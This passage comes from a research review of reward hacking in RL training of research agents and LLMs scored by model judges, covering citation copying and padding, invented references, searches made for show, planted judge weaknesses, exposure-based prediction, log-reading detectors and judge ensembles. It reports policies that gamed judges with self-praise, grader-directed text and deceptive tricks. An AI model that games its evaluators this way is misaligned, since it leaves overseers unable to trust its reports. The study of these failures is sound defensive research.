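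Pham and colleagues tested the method on four models and five question collections, three of which they had not used in training. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether the passages supported the sentences the models had written themselves. The share of these sentences that were unsupported fell in all 20 combinations of model and collection, by a median of 38%. Measured with another checker, the number of supported original sentences per answer rose by a median of 46%. Copying, empty sentences and refusals fell below their original levels in every combination.

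Under the rubric rewards discussed earlier, models made more incorrect claims as their answers grew. But here, the number of unsupported original sentences per answer fell in 16 of the 20 combinations, even though the number of supported ones increased.

Both parts of the method seem to matter. When Pham and colleagues rewarded each sentence for support but left out the tests for copying and emptiness, models copied more than before in every combination. When they kept the tests but went back to one advantage per answer, the error rate rose on four of the five question sets.

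Two trained annotators also checked the result without knowing which model had written each sentence. For each of 250 questions, they judged one randomly chosen original sentence from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model before training and one from after. The share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%, a statistically significant difference. That is a relative fall of about 25%, while Gemma's figures for the same model and question collection imply about 38%. The two measurements used different samples of sentences, but the smaller fall found by the annotators is a reason to treat the model judge's estimate as optimistic.

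The effect on whole answers was smaller. Two model judges rated the new answers about as good as the original model's. In 75 comparisons across the models and question collections, human annotators preferred the new answer 22 times, preferred the original 12 times, and called 41 ties. The method made individual sentences more reliable without an obvious loss of quality, but its benefit to someone reading a whole answer is less certain.

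When the passages didn't contain an answer, the trained models answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly declined, and on those questions the judge usually preferred the refusal. The copy test checks only for matching words, so a close paraphrase counts as original. Pham and colleagues looked for signs that the models had learned to exploit this and found fewer near-copies than before in 17 of the 20 combinations.

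A research agent could respond differently because it chooses its own sources. It might search for pages with sentences that are easy to copy or paraphrase, or it might find better evidence for a claim it would otherwise have dropped. Pham and colleagues' equation applies to any reward that averages support over sentences. DR Tulu's average F1 has nearly the same form, so it also rises with copying if copied claims are better supported. But DR Tulu was also scored against a rubric, on which a 14-word answer would do poorly.

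### Does training teach models to invent references?

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this with models that answered from memory. After registering his predictions, he asked 12 saved versions of open models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The versions came from three model families, and each family had one version from before post-training (the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant) and one from after each stage. Automated searches, followed by a model judge with web access, checked whether the cited works existed.

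The questions asked for well-known works, real but rarely cited works, or works that don't exist. Naboulsi predicted that invented citations would increase most steeply for the rarely cited works. A model is unlikely to remember these works, so if training rewards answers that look well sourced, the model should be especially likely to invent a reference.

The prediction failed. The share of answers with at least one invented citation rose on those questions, from an estimated 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after the last stage. But it rose about as steeply on questions about well-known works, and the predicted difference was not statistically significant. Naboulsi added three more model versions, which raised the chance of detecting an effect of the expected size from 73% to 83%. The difference was still not significant, and it was now slightly in the opposite direction.

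The overall rise is also weaker evidence than it looks. The original models seldom cited anything, so they had few chances to invent a reference. One of them gave a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for its final version. Most of the rise had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers and no judge scores its output, so optimising a reward can't be the direct cause of most of it.

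Naboulsi's clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the share of answers with an invented citation rose from 34% to 74% in the post-trained models. The share fell from 9% to 1% in the three original models, but rose in a fourth that he added later. When the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, about 45% of the post-trained models' answers contained invented citations, so length doesn't explain most of the increase.

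These models had no search tool. A model that is asked for two sources and can't look any up may invent them simply because it has learned to follow instructions. Naboulsi acknowledges this and concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. Proving it would require changing the reward during training and measuring whether the number of invented citations changes.

Invented references are much easier to detect when an agent searches, because the software keeps a record of what its tools returned. DR Tulu's format share uses that record. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also uses it in the reward for training one agent to review research papers and another to answer reviews. Both agents search an index of about 593,000 computer science papers, and the reward checks their citations against the search log. A match shows that the agent found the paper,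 but not that the paper supports the criticism it is cited for.

### How strong is the evidence for citation padding?

The search log can't prevent padding either, because an agent can cite many papers that it did retrieve. Su and colleagues therefore also limit citations relative to sources, to guard against what they call citation stuffing. An agent could stay within this limit and still cite papers that add nothing, and the limit could also restrict a review that needs many sources. The developers considered stuffing a risk, but we can't tell from the safeguard how common it would be otherwise.

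Naboulsi showed that a scorer that doesn't check whether cited works exist could encourage padding. He trained a simple model to score answers on surface features of their citations, such as their number and format. On pairs of answers from a different model family, it scored the post-trained model's answer higher 86% of the time, and further checks showed that this was due to the number of citations. Nobody used this scorer to train a model, however, and a judge that reads the sources might behave quite differently.

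DR Tulu's citation scores give no clear evidence of padding. On a benchmark of scientific questions, its citation precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5 during reinforcement learning, and its citation recall rose from 51.6 to 71.6. Precision would probably have fallen if the model had learned to add many irrelevant citations. Redundant citations to relevant sources could still have become more common, because they needn't lower either score.

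DR Tulu averages 35.8 citations per report, or about 19 per thousand words if the reported lengths are in words. OpenAI's agent averages about 12 per thousand. Ai2 ScholarQA, a fixed sequence of steps built around a Claude model, averages 29, and its citation precision is higher than DR Tulu's, so a large number of citations isn't by itself a sign of padding. Shao and colleagues don't report how many citations DR Tulu gave before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from these figures whether the number grew.

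One of DR Tulu's published reports looks padded with citations. The report, on a genetic variant linked to migraine, cites the same PubMed entry six times for nearly the same statement about ataxia. It also attaches citations to its own suggestions for experiments. To support the need for further study of such variants, it cites a page whose title describes a list of 90 known variants. But DR Tulu's instructions required it to support every non-trivial claim with evidence, which could produce this style without any citation reward.

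The direct evidence that training causes research agents to pad their reports with citations is weak. There is a plausible incentive, at least one report that looks padded, and a safeguard against padding, but none of these studies counted needless citations in an agent's reports before and after training. The evidence for copying is much stronger, although the controlled evidence comes from models that didn't search.

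### Searches made for show

DR Tulu also had a small reward for searching, equal to the number of non-blank searches divided by three, with a maximum of 1. An agent could earn the full reward with three irrelevant searches, though the cap meant that more searches would not increase it.

DR Tulu averaged three or four tool calls per question during training, which is close to the cap. The reward may have had little effect on that number, because the example sessions used to fine-tune the agent for long answers already averaged between 3.1 and 5.4 calls. The count also doesn't show whether the agent used what it found. Su and colleagues require their agents to search at least once per session, but an agent could meet that requirement and still ignore the results.

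*Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes search agents that raised their reward by making tool calls that looked correct without really using the results, a problem it calls tool-call hacking. The agents came to rely repeatedly on a single source, and the material they cited only weakly supported their answers.

The remedy rewards an agent for showing that the evidence affected its work. The agent has to identify the evidence it uses as it reasons, and the training procedure checks that these references are valid. The procedure also changes the retrieved evidence to see whether the agent's output changes too. If an agent claims to rely on a study of congestion charges but would write the same thing with the study's contents changed, it probably wasn't using the study. The procedure also rewards final answers that agree with the evidence. The trained agents gave more accurate and better-supported answers,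 and their use of tools was more balanced. The tests used question-answering benchmarks, so they don't show how well the method would work for a long report, where removing one source may rightly change only a sentence.

An agent can also skip the research and guess. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) addresses this in agents trained on hard search questions, where the usual reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Suppose the question is when a congestion charge began in the city whose mayor wrote a certain book. An agent could guess London and give the right year without identifying the author. The reward would reinforce the guess as strongly as a proper search.

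The paper proposes citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR), which split the question into facts: who wrote the book, which city that person governed, and when the charge began. To earn credit for a fact, the agent has to name the person or place involved, cite a source that supports the fact, and connect it to the final answer. The agent earns nothing for a well-sourced fact that doesn't connect to the answer, which removes one incentive for padding. Training combines this score with the reward for a correct answer. Agents trained this way took fewer shortcuts and did better on several search benchmarks than agents trained on the final answer alone.

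Requiring the facts to connect works well for these questions because each has a single answer at the end of the chain. A report on whether congestion charges reduce pollution has no single answer, so a judge would have to decide which facts are relevant, and the agent could try to exploit that decision too.

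## Which weaknesses of a judge does training find first?

GRPO compares only answers that the policy has written, so training reinforces a habit only if the policy already produces it sometimes and the judge rewards it. A judge can therefore have a serious weakness that never affects training. For example, a judge that gives full marks to reports in verse does no harm if the policy never writes verse.

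Two groups of researchers tested which weaknesses training finds first. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave a judge known weaknesses and recorded when the policy found them. Lyu and colleagues used judges that already had weaknesses and controlled how often the policy produced patterns that might exploit them.

### Planting a weakness in the judge

Wang and colleagues built a test environment called CHERRL, in which Qwen3.5-27B scores every answer twice. One pass grades the answer against the rubric and gives a clean score from 0 to 1. The other only checks whether the answer shows one chosen habit. The two results make up the reward:

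reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer shows the habit, 0 if not)

Because the researchers record both parts, they can see how much of a rising reward comes from the habit. The clean score still comes from a model, so two of the researchers checked it by grading answers from 24 sampled steps. Their grades differed from the clean scores by 0.095 on average.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, which answered without search. The four habits were using chosen words, adding blessing phrases, praising its own answer and following a set format. Wang and colleagues planted each habit in two runs, one on instruction-following tasks and one on health questions. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the average bonus had clearly grown and the habit had become common among top-scoring answers. To avoid depending on one definition of "clearly" and "common", they tried 12 pairs of thresholds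 and took the step that came up most often.

The policy exploited six of the eight planted weaknesses:

| Habit | Task | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | 68 | 1.02 |
| Chosen words | Health | 91 | 0.91 |
| Chosen words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Set format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
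| Blessing phrases | Instructions | None | Not given |
| Set format | Health | None | Not given |

In the last two runs, the policy never learned to earn a bonus worth half the maximum clean score, although it was available throughout. Wang and colleagues suspect these habits were too rare in those tasks for training to reinforce, but they didn't test this.

Weaknesses that training found later were no less harmful. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained on the clean score alone reached 47.4. The model that learned to use the chosen words scored 44.4, and the one that learned to praise itself scored 36.1. Self-praise also did the most damage on the instruction-following benchmark. Other teams have seen self-praise emerge in training without planting it.

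### Habits that accompany good answers

The odds ratio in the table measures whether a habit is more typical of good answers, meaning those with a clean score above 0.5, than of poor ones. Suppose 20 of 100 good answers and 10 of 100 poor ones contain a blessing. The odds of a blessing are 20 to 80, or 0.25, among the good answers and 10 to 90, or 0.111, among the poor ones, so the odds ratio is 0.25 divided by 0.111, or 2.25. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the habit is more typical of poor answers. Wang and colleagues calculated the ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun.

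A habit that accompanies good answers should spread sooner because GRPO reinforces whole answers. If the habit adds a bonus of 0.5, an answer with the habit and a clean score of 0.8 gets 1.3, which is probably higher than most of its group. An answer with the habit and a clean score of 0.3 gets 0.8, no more than a good answer without the habit. Training on the clean score also makes good answers more common, along with whatever habits they contain, even before the bonus has much effect.

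Within each task, a lower odds ratio always went with a later onset. Chance alone would put both sets of three runs in that order one time in 36. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 instead of 0.5, and report that the relation held each time, but their figures contradict this. With both of the new bonuses, the set format had a higher odds ratio than the chosen words (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), yet the policy found it much later (step 316 against 133, and step 262 against 70). These two runs used different tasks, which may explain the discrepancy. The remaining evidence for the pattern is mostly the result for self-praise, which had by far the lowest odds ratios and came last on both tasks.

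The odds ratio also leaves out how common a habit is. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) varied both how common a phrase was and whether it usually came with right or wrong answers. They trained small models on arithmetic with a program that checked answers correctly, except that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen three-word phrase, and they repeated this with many phrases. Common phrases that usually came with wrong answers ruined the model's arithmetic, while common phrases that came with right answers only stopped it from improving. Rare phrases that came with right answers became more common as right answers did, while those that came with wrong answers became rarer and had no effect.

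*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which a model was trained with checkers that accepted any answer containing a certain word. The model reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct checker and 64.3% when the accepted word was a polite opening word. When the accepted word was the name of a programming language, accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write code it couldn't run and then give an arbitrary number.

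Once a policy has found a habit, the habit seems to spread more slowly if it is harder to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each habit, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for words, blessings and self-praise, but only 66% of the time for the set format. The format also spread slowest in training, taking about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of answers, whichever bonus they used.

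### Can an agent find the onset in the logs?

CHERRL supplies a known onset of reward hacking, so Wang and colleagues could use it to test detectors. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent reads a copy of the training logs that includes the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compares early and late answers, hypothesizes what has changed, counts how often the suspected behavior occurs, and narrows down the step at which it took hold.

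They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a fixed monitor that reads three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The table adds up how far each detector's estimates were from the reference onsets:

| Detector | Total error (steps) | Runs missed, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 |
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 |
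| Claude Code with three Claude models | 269 to 420 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 in three runs | 3 |
| Fixed monitor that also sees the scores | 300 in three runs | 3 |

The best agent's error totaled 120 steps, 82 of them from the set-format run. Exploitation grew so gradually in that run that its onset ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on which of the 12 threshold pairs was used. A search cost about 5 cents, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with Claude Opus.

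The agent was better at identifying when exploitation began than what form it took. In the health run with chosen words, it said the problem was growing length, although its evidence included the planted phrase. The agent also needs to check the middle of the run. In an exploratory trial with an older model, it compared only the first and last steps and put the onset at step 631 instead of 116. A more serious limitation is that the policy had exploited the judge in all six test runs, so the tests don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a run without exploitation.

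### Multiplying the policy's rate by the judge's

Lyu and colleagues tried to predict, before training, which exploit would come first in their maths runs. They used 14 known patterns that contain no real mathematics, such as stray symbols, bare claims of correctness and text posing as instructions to the grader. For each pattern they calculated its exposure:

exposure = share of the policy's answers that show the pattern × share of these that the judge wrongly accepts

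Suppose the policy produces pattern A in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. The policy produces pattern B in 1% of its answers, but the judge accepts it 90% of the time. A's exposure is 0.02 × 0.6, or 1.2%, and B's is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9%. With 256 answers per training step, as in these experiments, the policy receives about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step from A and about 2.3 from B. Training should find A first, although the judge is worse at rejecting B.

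To separate the two rates, Lyu and colleagues varied how often the policy produced each pattern while each judge's error rate for that pattern stayed the same. They fine-tuned three versions of the policy on its own correct answers, replacing some with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third.

In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the first pattern the policy exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in 6 runs, and the one the policy produced most often in 2. In 5 runs, it had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest production rate.

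In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the two rates would predict different winners. In one run, the policy produced the first pattern in 2.1% of its answers and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, while the second appeared in 0.6% of answers and was accepted 90% of the time. They recorded their predictions before training, and those based on exposure were correct in all six runs about both the winner and the range of steps for its onset.

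A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. The policy exploited one judge in all three runs on hard problems, even though that judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers. It exploited another judge, which was 93.3% accurate, in only one of three runs. The more accurate judge accepted two of the planted patterns far more often than the other did.

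Exposure also predicted timing. Doubling it roughly halved the number of steps before onset, and no pattern that started below about 1.9 undeserved rewards per step reached onset within the 300 steps of a main run. This relationship may not generalize far. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes in the automatic tests. Policies that used the loophole more often before training did not necessarily get to using it in half their answers any sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and chance all affected the timing.

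Exposure predicts only which exploit spreads first. Once pattern A, which the judge accepts 60% of the time, fills most of a group, the group's average score approaches 60%. A then gains little, while pattern B, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, still scores above average when it appears. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the pattern that the judge accepted more often overtook the one that had spread first. Fixing the first exploit in a judge may likewise only allow another to spread.

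### Why hard questions matter

In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policy exploited the judge only when trained on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. They also trained on easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven. They ran 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems, and in seven of those pairs the policy exploited the judge in the run on hard problems.

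The advantage formula explains much of this. When the judge either accepts or rejects each answer in a group of eight, and q is the share it accepts, every accepted answer gets

advantage = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

If the judge accepts only an empty answer out of eight (q = 1/8), that answer's advantage is 2.47. If the judge also accepts five proper solutions (q = 6/8), the empty answer's advantage is only 0.54. In the first ten steps of training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of answers to easy problems. An accepted exploit therefore received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

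Exploits also fail more often than proper solutions do on easy problems. A pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers, which Lyu and colleagues express in a refined score:

expected push = policy's rate × (acceptance of the pattern − average acceptance) / √(average acceptance × (1 − average acceptance))

For patterns A and B, with average acceptance set at 20% for hard problems and 64% for easy ones, the score comes out as follows:

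| Pattern | Hard problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| A (2% of answers, accepted 60% of the time) | +0.020 | −0.002 |
| B (1% of answers, accepted 90% of the time) | +0.018 | +0.005 |

On easy problems, A would become rarer despite its higher exposure. Lyu and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated four runs with one pattern blocked. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would spread in three of the runs. In the fourth, the predicted pattern never spread. The judge accepted it 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for the policy's answers in general.

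The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. But Deng and colleagues' programming runs also suggest that difficulty matters. Policies that started with easy problems began exploiting the tests earlier than policies given the problems in many other orders. They suggest this happens because the hard problems come later, when the policy has already discovered an exploit and produces few correct solutions to compete with it.

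### From planted patterns to research reports

Neither set of experiments resembles the training of a research agent. Wang and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter policy and invented the weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues used real weaknesses of real judges, but they tested a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on maths problems and had to plant the patterns. Before planting, only 19 of 174,760 answers showed any of the 14 patterns, which was too few for exploitation to start even if the judge had accepted every one. The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation.

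Training can also exploit a judge's ordinary mistakes, which nobody has to plant. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths, using judges that saw no reference answer. When the smaller policy was trained with one of these judges, the share of its test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. The accepted wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with a slip, such as a correct method followed by a wrong final sum. Small policies make such mistakes constantly, so training had plenty of examples to reinforce from the start. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less.

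Research reports probably resemble this case more than the planted one, since an agent can mention a topic without making the required claim and doesn't have to stumble on a strange string to do it. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed up to a fifth of all criteria in the runs of Mahmoud and colleagues. That rate combines how often the policy falls short with how often the judge misses it, so it works like a total exposure for all the judge's misreadings. The models in those runs didn't search, but the figure suggests that training on rubrics can start with a lot of undeserved credit.

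Exposure would need to be adapted to rank a report judge's weaknesses. In the maths runs, a pattern replaced the whole answer and earned either full reward or none. A report can contain several bad habits alongside good research, and each false credit adds only part of the score. The ranking would therefore need to account for each false credit's weight in the rubric and the quality of the reports it tends to appear in. The odds ratio would be useful for the second. Question difficulty may matter less, because GRPO can magnify a small false credit whenever a group's scores are close, whether the question is hard or easy.

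*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* measures how often judges accept bad citations, testing eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and sources, many of them deliberately faulty. Judges with similar overall accuracy differed considerably in this rate. The benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would produce bad citations during training, because the researchers chose how many faults to include and trained no agent. Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained agents in order to examine errors in how their work is checked. Of the 46 training studies in their review, 44 used a Qwen model.

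A developer could estimate which weaknesses a particular agent will exploit first without training it. The untrained agent would write several hundred reports, and the training judge and a reference judge would grade them against the same rubrics. For each kind of mistake, such as a topic-only match or an unsupported citation, the developer would add up the rubric weight that the training judge credited but the reference judge did not. The mistake with the largest total would be the best guess. The developer would need to update this estimate during training, because the agent's habits and the competition within each group change.

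## Do stronger judges or several judges prevent exploitation?

During training, agents learn to produce what the judge wrongly accepts, so the obvious remedies are a judge that makes fewer mistakes or a panel of judges that must agree. Stronger judges have greatly reduced exploitation but haven't ended it. Panels help only if their members make different mistakes, and researchers have mostly used them to measure exploitation rather than to supply the training reward.

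### What a stronger judge changed

To choose their training judges, Mahmoud and colleagues had candidate models grade the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. They compared the verdicts with the majority verdict of their three-model panel. In this table, a wrong pass is a criterion that the candidate credited and the panel's majority did not. All figures are percentages of criteria:

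| Judge | Medicine, agreement | Medicine, wrong passes | Science, agreement | Science, wrong passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 4.4 | 93.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 92.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 5.0 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 67.5 | 31.0 |

The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With GPT-4o-mini, the exploitation rate (the share of newly credited weight that the whole panel rejects) climbed to 65% in medicine and 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. GPT-OSS-120B also gave about a seventh as many false credits as GPT-4o-mini.

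The policy trained with the strong judge also did better on HealthBench. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then declined. So the strong judge raised the peak and prevented most of the later loss. There was only one run per judge, though, so chance could account for some of the difference.

Developers still train with weak judges partly because of cost. In the medical runs, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of about 12,500 questions, and training went through the questions five times, so the judge had to grade about a million answers, each against a whole rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues describe GPT-OSS-120B as substantially more expensive to run than GPT-4o-mini.

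Judges that reason before grading need even more computing power. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 32 processors to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge.

In the table, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel almost as often as the model six times its size, so it may be a cheaper option. But Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy with it, and the maths runs by Lyu and colleagues showed that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether a policy will exploit it.

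### What a better judge cannot repair

Even a perfect judge can't apply criteria that the rubric leaves out, so a better judge should remove only part of the harm. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the decline in overall quality remained under the strong judge. On a seven-point scale, graded without the rubric, the trained policies lost this much compared with the untrained model:

| Subject | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
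|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

(These figures seem to come from GPT-5.4 alone. The full panel put the medical decline under the strong judge at 1.02.)

The strong judge removed more than half of the decline in medicine and about four-fifths of it in science. Even in science, the trained policy's answers won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model's. Misread criteria explain little of the remaining decline in medicine, so reducing it further would require changing the rubric.

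### When the exploit also fools stronger judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training with a better judge can lead a model to exploits that also work on other judges. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its 0-to-9 grades. Some of these judges reasoned before grading, while others graded immediately. They then used the judges to train models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on general instruction following, which involved no searching.

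After fine-tuning, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with GPT-OSS-120B to a similar degree on a fixed set of answers. But policies trained with the non-reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from those judges while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B eventually fell. Policies trained with the reasoning judges earned high scores from GPT-OSS-120B too.

The answers showed, however, that the policies had learned a systematic way to deceive judges instead of serving the user, even though the judges' instructions included a rule against such tricks. The method also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. On a creative-writing benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, a policy with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

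In this case, tracking a stronger reference judge's scores would have made exploitation look like improvement. The reasoning judges were trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, which probably explains why they shared its weaknesses. GPT-4.1 also comes from OpenAI, so a judge from another company might have been harder to exploit.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that larger judges were often easier to fool. The judges compared answers with a reference solution, and they often accepted empty openings such as "Solution" as correct answers. Medium-sized judges offered the best balance of accuracy and resistance. Comparing an answer with a reference is much simpler than grading a report, so the pattern may not hold for judges of reports.

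How a developer uses a judge may matter as much as which judge it is. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with each of five judges. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 97% of the trained model's answers reached a limit of about 4,000 characters, compared with 43% for GPT-4o-mini and 4% before training. Mahmoud and colleagues found the opposite, with answers growing less under GPT-OSS-120B.

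The grading method is a likely reason. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the judge for an explanation and a verdict on every criterion, whereas Liu, Harrington and colleagues asked for one overall rating and kept the judge's reasoning to a minimum. The policies also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

### How several judges combine

The simplest way to combine judges is to average their scores. A stricter method takes the lowest score. Suppose a sound report deserves 0.6 and all three judges give it that score. A vague report deserves 0.4, but some of the judges are fooled into giving it 0.9:

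| Scores for the vague report | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One judge fooled: 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| All three fooled: 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the fooled judge alone supplied the reward, training would favour the vague report. When only one of the three judges is fooled, the sound report has a slightly higher mean score and a clearly higher minimum score. Using the mean or the minimum doesn't help when all three judges make the same mistake.

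Judges can also vote on each criterion. Under unanimity, a report earns credit only if every judge passes it. Suppose each judge wrongly passes 10% of the criteria that reports fail to meet and wrongly rejects 5% of those they do meet, and the judges' errors are independent:

| Rule | Unmet criteria passed | Met criteria rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
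| All three must agree | 0.1% | 14.3% |

Requiring a unanimous vote almost eliminates false credit, but it also denies credit for about one in seven criteria that the report meets. If the judges always make the same mistakes, all three rules have the same error rates as one judge, which are 10% for false credit and 5% for wrongly denied credit.

Real judges probably fall somewhere in between. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, which suggests a limit on what a second judge can catch. But two judges can make the same kind of mistake, such as overlooking missing parts, on different answers, and the study doesn't report how often both passed the same unmet criterion.

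Training also makes the mistakes that judges share more important, even if they are rare at first, because a panel of three gives full credit to an answer that fools every judge and little to one that fools a single judge.

Choosing judges from different companies should reduce the overlap. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge recorded a much smaller decline than a judge from another family.

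### What ensembles of reward models achieved

Researchers first tested the idea on reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting point and the order of the examples. A much larger reward model labelled the training data and served as the measure of true quality. In some experiments, the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the examples.

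They compared the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean score − λ × variance of the scores

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. If five models score an answer at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the mean is 2 and the variance is 4. With λ = 0.5, which worked best in one of the tests, the reward is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, so fooling one model no longer raises the reward.

The researchers first used the ensembles to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers, without any training. True quality never fell when they used the minimum or the disagreement penalty, but it fell when they used the mean with mislabelled examples.

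Exploitation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious methods reduced the decline, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger and noticeably reduced performance.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences and labels. They compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The separately pretrained ensembles did better. When used to choose among several summaries by mean score, they selected summaries that beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model.

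Models trained with reinforcement learning still learned to exploit errors that all members of the ensemble shared. The share of assistant answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of the answers people had compared. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence they shared with the source text. When the reward was for factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

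Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles fail when training moves the policy's outputs far from the reward models' training examples. All the reward models can then make the same wrong guess, so their agreement doesn't mean the score is right. Model judges differ from one another more than these reward models did, but much of their training data probably overlaps.

### Panels as the reward

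Few researchers have trained a model on the scores of a panel of language-model judges. *Writing-RL* (2025) describes training models for long-form writing with one judge and using different judges only for evaluation. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that training with a panel might make its method work better on unfamiliar judges. The researchers used only one judge because each additional judge would increase delays, failed requests and costs.

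The clearest test comes from Liu, Harrington and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer medical questions using pairs of judges. The model didn't search. GPT-4o-mini graded the results on HealthBench:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| Average of these two | 0.307 |
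| Average of these two, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| Same pair and weighting, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

A plain average of the judges' ratings did worse than the better judge alone. Another method is to drop disagreements. When two ratings are too far apart, the training software replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. The answer's advantage is then zero, so training neither reinforces nor discourages it. With Gemini and DeepSeek as judges, this affected only about 5% of answers.

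An exploit that fools one judge badly enough would therefore stop earning rewards, but training wouldn't push the policy away from it, as using the minimum score could. If the exploit fooled both judges equally, it would still earn its full reward.

Confidence weighting uses the probabilities a judge assigns to each rating:

confidence = 1 / (1 + variance of the rating)

Suppose one judge rates an answer 5 with full confidence, while the other is evenly split between 2 and 4. Their average ratings are 5 and 3, and their confidences are 1 and 0.5. Weighting by confidence gives an average of 4.33, compared with a plain average of 4. The weighting helps if the confident judge is right, but it increases the error if an exploit produced that judge's rating.

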